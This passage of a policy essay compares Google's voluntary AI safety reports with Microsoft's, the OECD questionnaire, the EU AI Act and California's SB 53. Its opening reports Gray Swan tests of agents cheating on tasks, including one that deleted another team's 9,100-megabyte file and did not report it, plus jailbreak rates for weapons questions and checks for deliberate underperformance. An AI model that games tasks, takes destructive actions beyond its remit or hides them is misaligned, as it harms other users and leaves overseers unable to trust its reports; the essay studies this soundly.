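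In December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests. One of them measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task or get a good score without doing the work properly. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports that Gray Swan puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

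The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others reported by InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
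| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic built the seven models that cheated least. Google's rates range from 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon, its newest model in the table, to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst result that InternetUA reports. These figures are averages over 25 scenarios, so 8.0 percent could mean that Gemini 4 Neon cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two and never in the other 23. In the second case, a customer whose work resembles one of those two scenarios would encounter far more cheating than other customers.

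These results don't contradict the February 2026 report, because Google released the models later and Gray Swan tested how they behave on ordinary tasks, not whether Chrome's safeguards would have stopped them. But the results show a gap in what Google covered. Its safeguards for Chrome mostly address attackers who manipulate the agent and actions the user should approve. No attacker was involved when the agent deleted another team's file, and Google's passages on testing agents don't mention cheating.

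It is less clear how much this matters for severe risks. The headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. That is plausible, since an agent that ignores the purpose of a low-stakes task might do the same with a high-stakes one, but the test covers only low-stakes tasks.

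Gray Swan also tests how well models refuse to help with weapons. Attempts to get past the safeguards of Gemini 4 Neon succeeded 5.7 percent of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2 percent for biological weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the rates were 1.4 and 2.9 percent. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to prevent developers from training on them, so readers can't check the questions.

Google's description of Gemini 3 as its "most secure model yet" needs a similar comparison, because it compares Gemini 3 only with Google's earlier models. When Gemini 3 Pro came out, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* judged that it led on nearly all general capability benchmarks but "trails other frontier systems in safety". Both statements can be true, but a buyer choosing between companies would need the newsletter's comparison.

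### Microsoft's reports and the other developers

Microsoft publishes the closest equivalent to Google's series. Its first *Responsible AI Transparency Report* came out in May 2024 and the second in June 2025. Both are organized around the same NIST functions that Google adopted.

Microsoft's count of its reviews is more informative than Google's because Microsoft says what kinds of project it counts. Its employees must report a project as a "sensitive use" if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. In its first report, Microsoft wrote that it had received more than 900 such cases since 2019, including 300 in 2023, and that nearly 70 percent of the 2023 cases involved generative AI. In the second, it put that share at 77 percent for 2024. Google reported more than 500 reviews for 2023 but did not define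 what needed a review.

Microsoft reports outcomes no better than Google does. It describes how its reviewers advised particular teams but doesn't say how many projects they refused or sent back, so readers can't compare how strict the two companies are.

Microsoft's second report addresses frontier risk by referring to the company's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, which covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Google offered roughly the same that year, a reference to a framework rather than a set of results. Microsoft was then mostly selling other companies' frontier models, so it had less to report about its own.

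OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish a yearly report of this kind. They publish a system card with each major model, usually including test results, and update their safety frameworks separately. Meta publishes documentation for individual models and a yearly human rights report that covers AI among other subjects.

Google now publishes safety reports on individual models as well as its yearly reports. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's approach to a single new model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on weapons, hacking, independent testing, monitoring after launch, and whether the model noticed that it was in a test or deliberately underperformed. None of the yearly reports covers any model in this much detail.

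Companies that report by model can provide information when people start using each model. But system cards don't cover company decisions such as refusing to build credit-scoring software or agreeing to supply an army. A yearly report is a natural place for these decisions, and in 2021 Google used its report to disclose the credit-scoring refusal.

### A fixed questionnaire

Google chooses which questions to address in its yearly reports. Under the Hiroshima Process reporting framework, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, instead asks AI developers a fixed list of questions about how they follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed on in 2023. Taking part is voluntary, and the OECD publishes the answers.

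Google (2025) submitted 28 pages in April 2025. Many answers repeat the February 2025 report almost word for word. For example, when asked how it classifies risks, Google gave two paragraphs from page 8 of that report and linked to the same page as support. The linked page contains the same claim but no evidence for it.

Even so, Google's answers included several facts missing from the yearly report. Google named the Responsibility and Safety Council, a Google DeepMind body that reviews early assessments of new capabilities and whose decisions "inform releases". It said that its Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels and alert thresholds. For Gemini 1.5, it wrote that outside testers included a government body, that they designed their own methods, and that some worked full-time while others spent one or two days a week. The February 2025 report refers to the council only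 as "senior internal experts" and omits the other details.

A fixed question is also useful when the company doesn't answer it. The OECD asked how a company's safety reports reflect significant new releases. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro a month earlier and published its model card late. It replied that its yearly reports "describe progress" on reducing risks across different releases, but it didn't name a release or a timetable. When the OECD asked what caveats apply to its use of risk measurements, Google described the measurements and gave no caveats.

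Google told the OECD plainly that its test results are in its technical reports and model cards, and that the yearly report covers its general methods. This is a fair description of the series since 2024, and more modest than the one Google gives in the yearly reports.

### Disclosure required by law

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 go further, because a company that breaks them can face a penalty.

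The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, give information to companies that build on them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The code of practice, which Google agreed to sign in July 2025, spells out how to comply. A signatory sends the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each of these models, including why it considers the risks acceptable. The public may get only a summary. Only the regulator can therefore see what Google leaves out of its yearly report, such as the thresholds for a launch.

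Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that give it incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. That would be about $12 billion if the Commission used the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which exceeded $400 billion in 2025. A misleading sentence in a voluntary yearly report wouldn't trigger this rule by itself.

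SB 53 carries smaller fines but covers more of what a company tells the public. The report it requires on each new frontier model must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators were involved, which Google took months to disclose for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

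The law also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. This applies to any such statement, not only those in documents the law requires, so a false claim about frontier safety in Google's yearly report could break the law unless Google made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Alphabet earns in less than two minutes, and only California's attorney general can seek it.

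| | Google's yearly report | OECD questionnaire | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the contents | Google | OECD | EU law and the code | California law |
| Compulsory | No | No | The Act is; signing the code is not | Yes |
| Who sees the details | Public | Public | AI Office; public may get summaries | Public, with permitted redactions; some reports go only to the state |
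| Penalty for false statements | None specific, except under SB 53 | None specific, except under SB 53 | Up to 3% of revenue, for information given to the Commission on request | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of what Google wrote about before 2023, such as biased image generators and software for judging borrowers, falls far below that threshold. On those subjects, the American public still relies mostly on voluntary reports and general laws against deception.

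### Does voluntary reporting track conduct?

Critics call it "ethics washing" when a company uses ethical language, boards or principles to look responsible and keep regulators away without changing what it does. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), the legal scholar Elettra Bietti accepts that companies do this but warns against dismissing all ethical work inside them as worthless. Her view fits Google's early reviews quite well, because they helped its reputation but also stopped some products.

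The best evidence on whether such reports match conduct comes from environmental reporting, where researchers can compare a company's account with its measured pollution. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure* (2011), by Eun-Hee Kim and Thomas Lyon, compared the greenhouse gas cuts that American electric utilities voluntarily reported to a government registry with their actual emissions. The registry let a utility report individual projects without reporting its total emissions. As a group, the utilities that took part reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas emissions fell at the utilities that did not take part.

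Those utilities didn't need to lie, because a company with ten power stations could report a real improvement at one and say nothing about the other nine. Google can likewise choose which cases and benchmark grades to publish, although nobody has measured its overall conduct the way Kim and Lyon could measure emissions.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Environmental Performance and Environmental Disclosure* (2008), by Peter Clarkson and colleagues, reached a more favourable result. It scored the voluntary disclosures of 191 American companies in five polluting industries, giving most of the points for facts that a heavy polluter would find hard to imitate, such as emissions figures. Companies that polluted less scored higher. The two studies are compatible because Clarkson and colleagues rewarded facts that were hard to imitate, while the registry accepted whatever successes a utility wanted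 to report.

There is less to measure for AI. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the promises they had made to the US government. The average score was a little above half of the available points. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues could score only what companies had made public, so a company with excellent security but no published account of it would also have scored zero. The study therefore shows that the promises didn't produce much disclosure, but not whether they changed what companies did.

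Defenders of voluntary reports can fairly reply that a public statement gives other people something to hold the company to. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that announcing ideals can improve a company even when it doesn't yet live up to them, because employees and critics start to demand that it does. Google's record has several examples. Employees could cite the 2018 Principles when they objected to a project, British parliamentarians used the company's Seoul commitments to press it about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three US senators quoted its old promises back to it when it dropped them.

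The parliamentarians got an answer about the government testers. The senators had a clear text to quote, but Google had already replaced it by the time they wrote. Even when Google can withdraw a promise without notice, doing so is embarrassing if somebody compares the old version with the new one.
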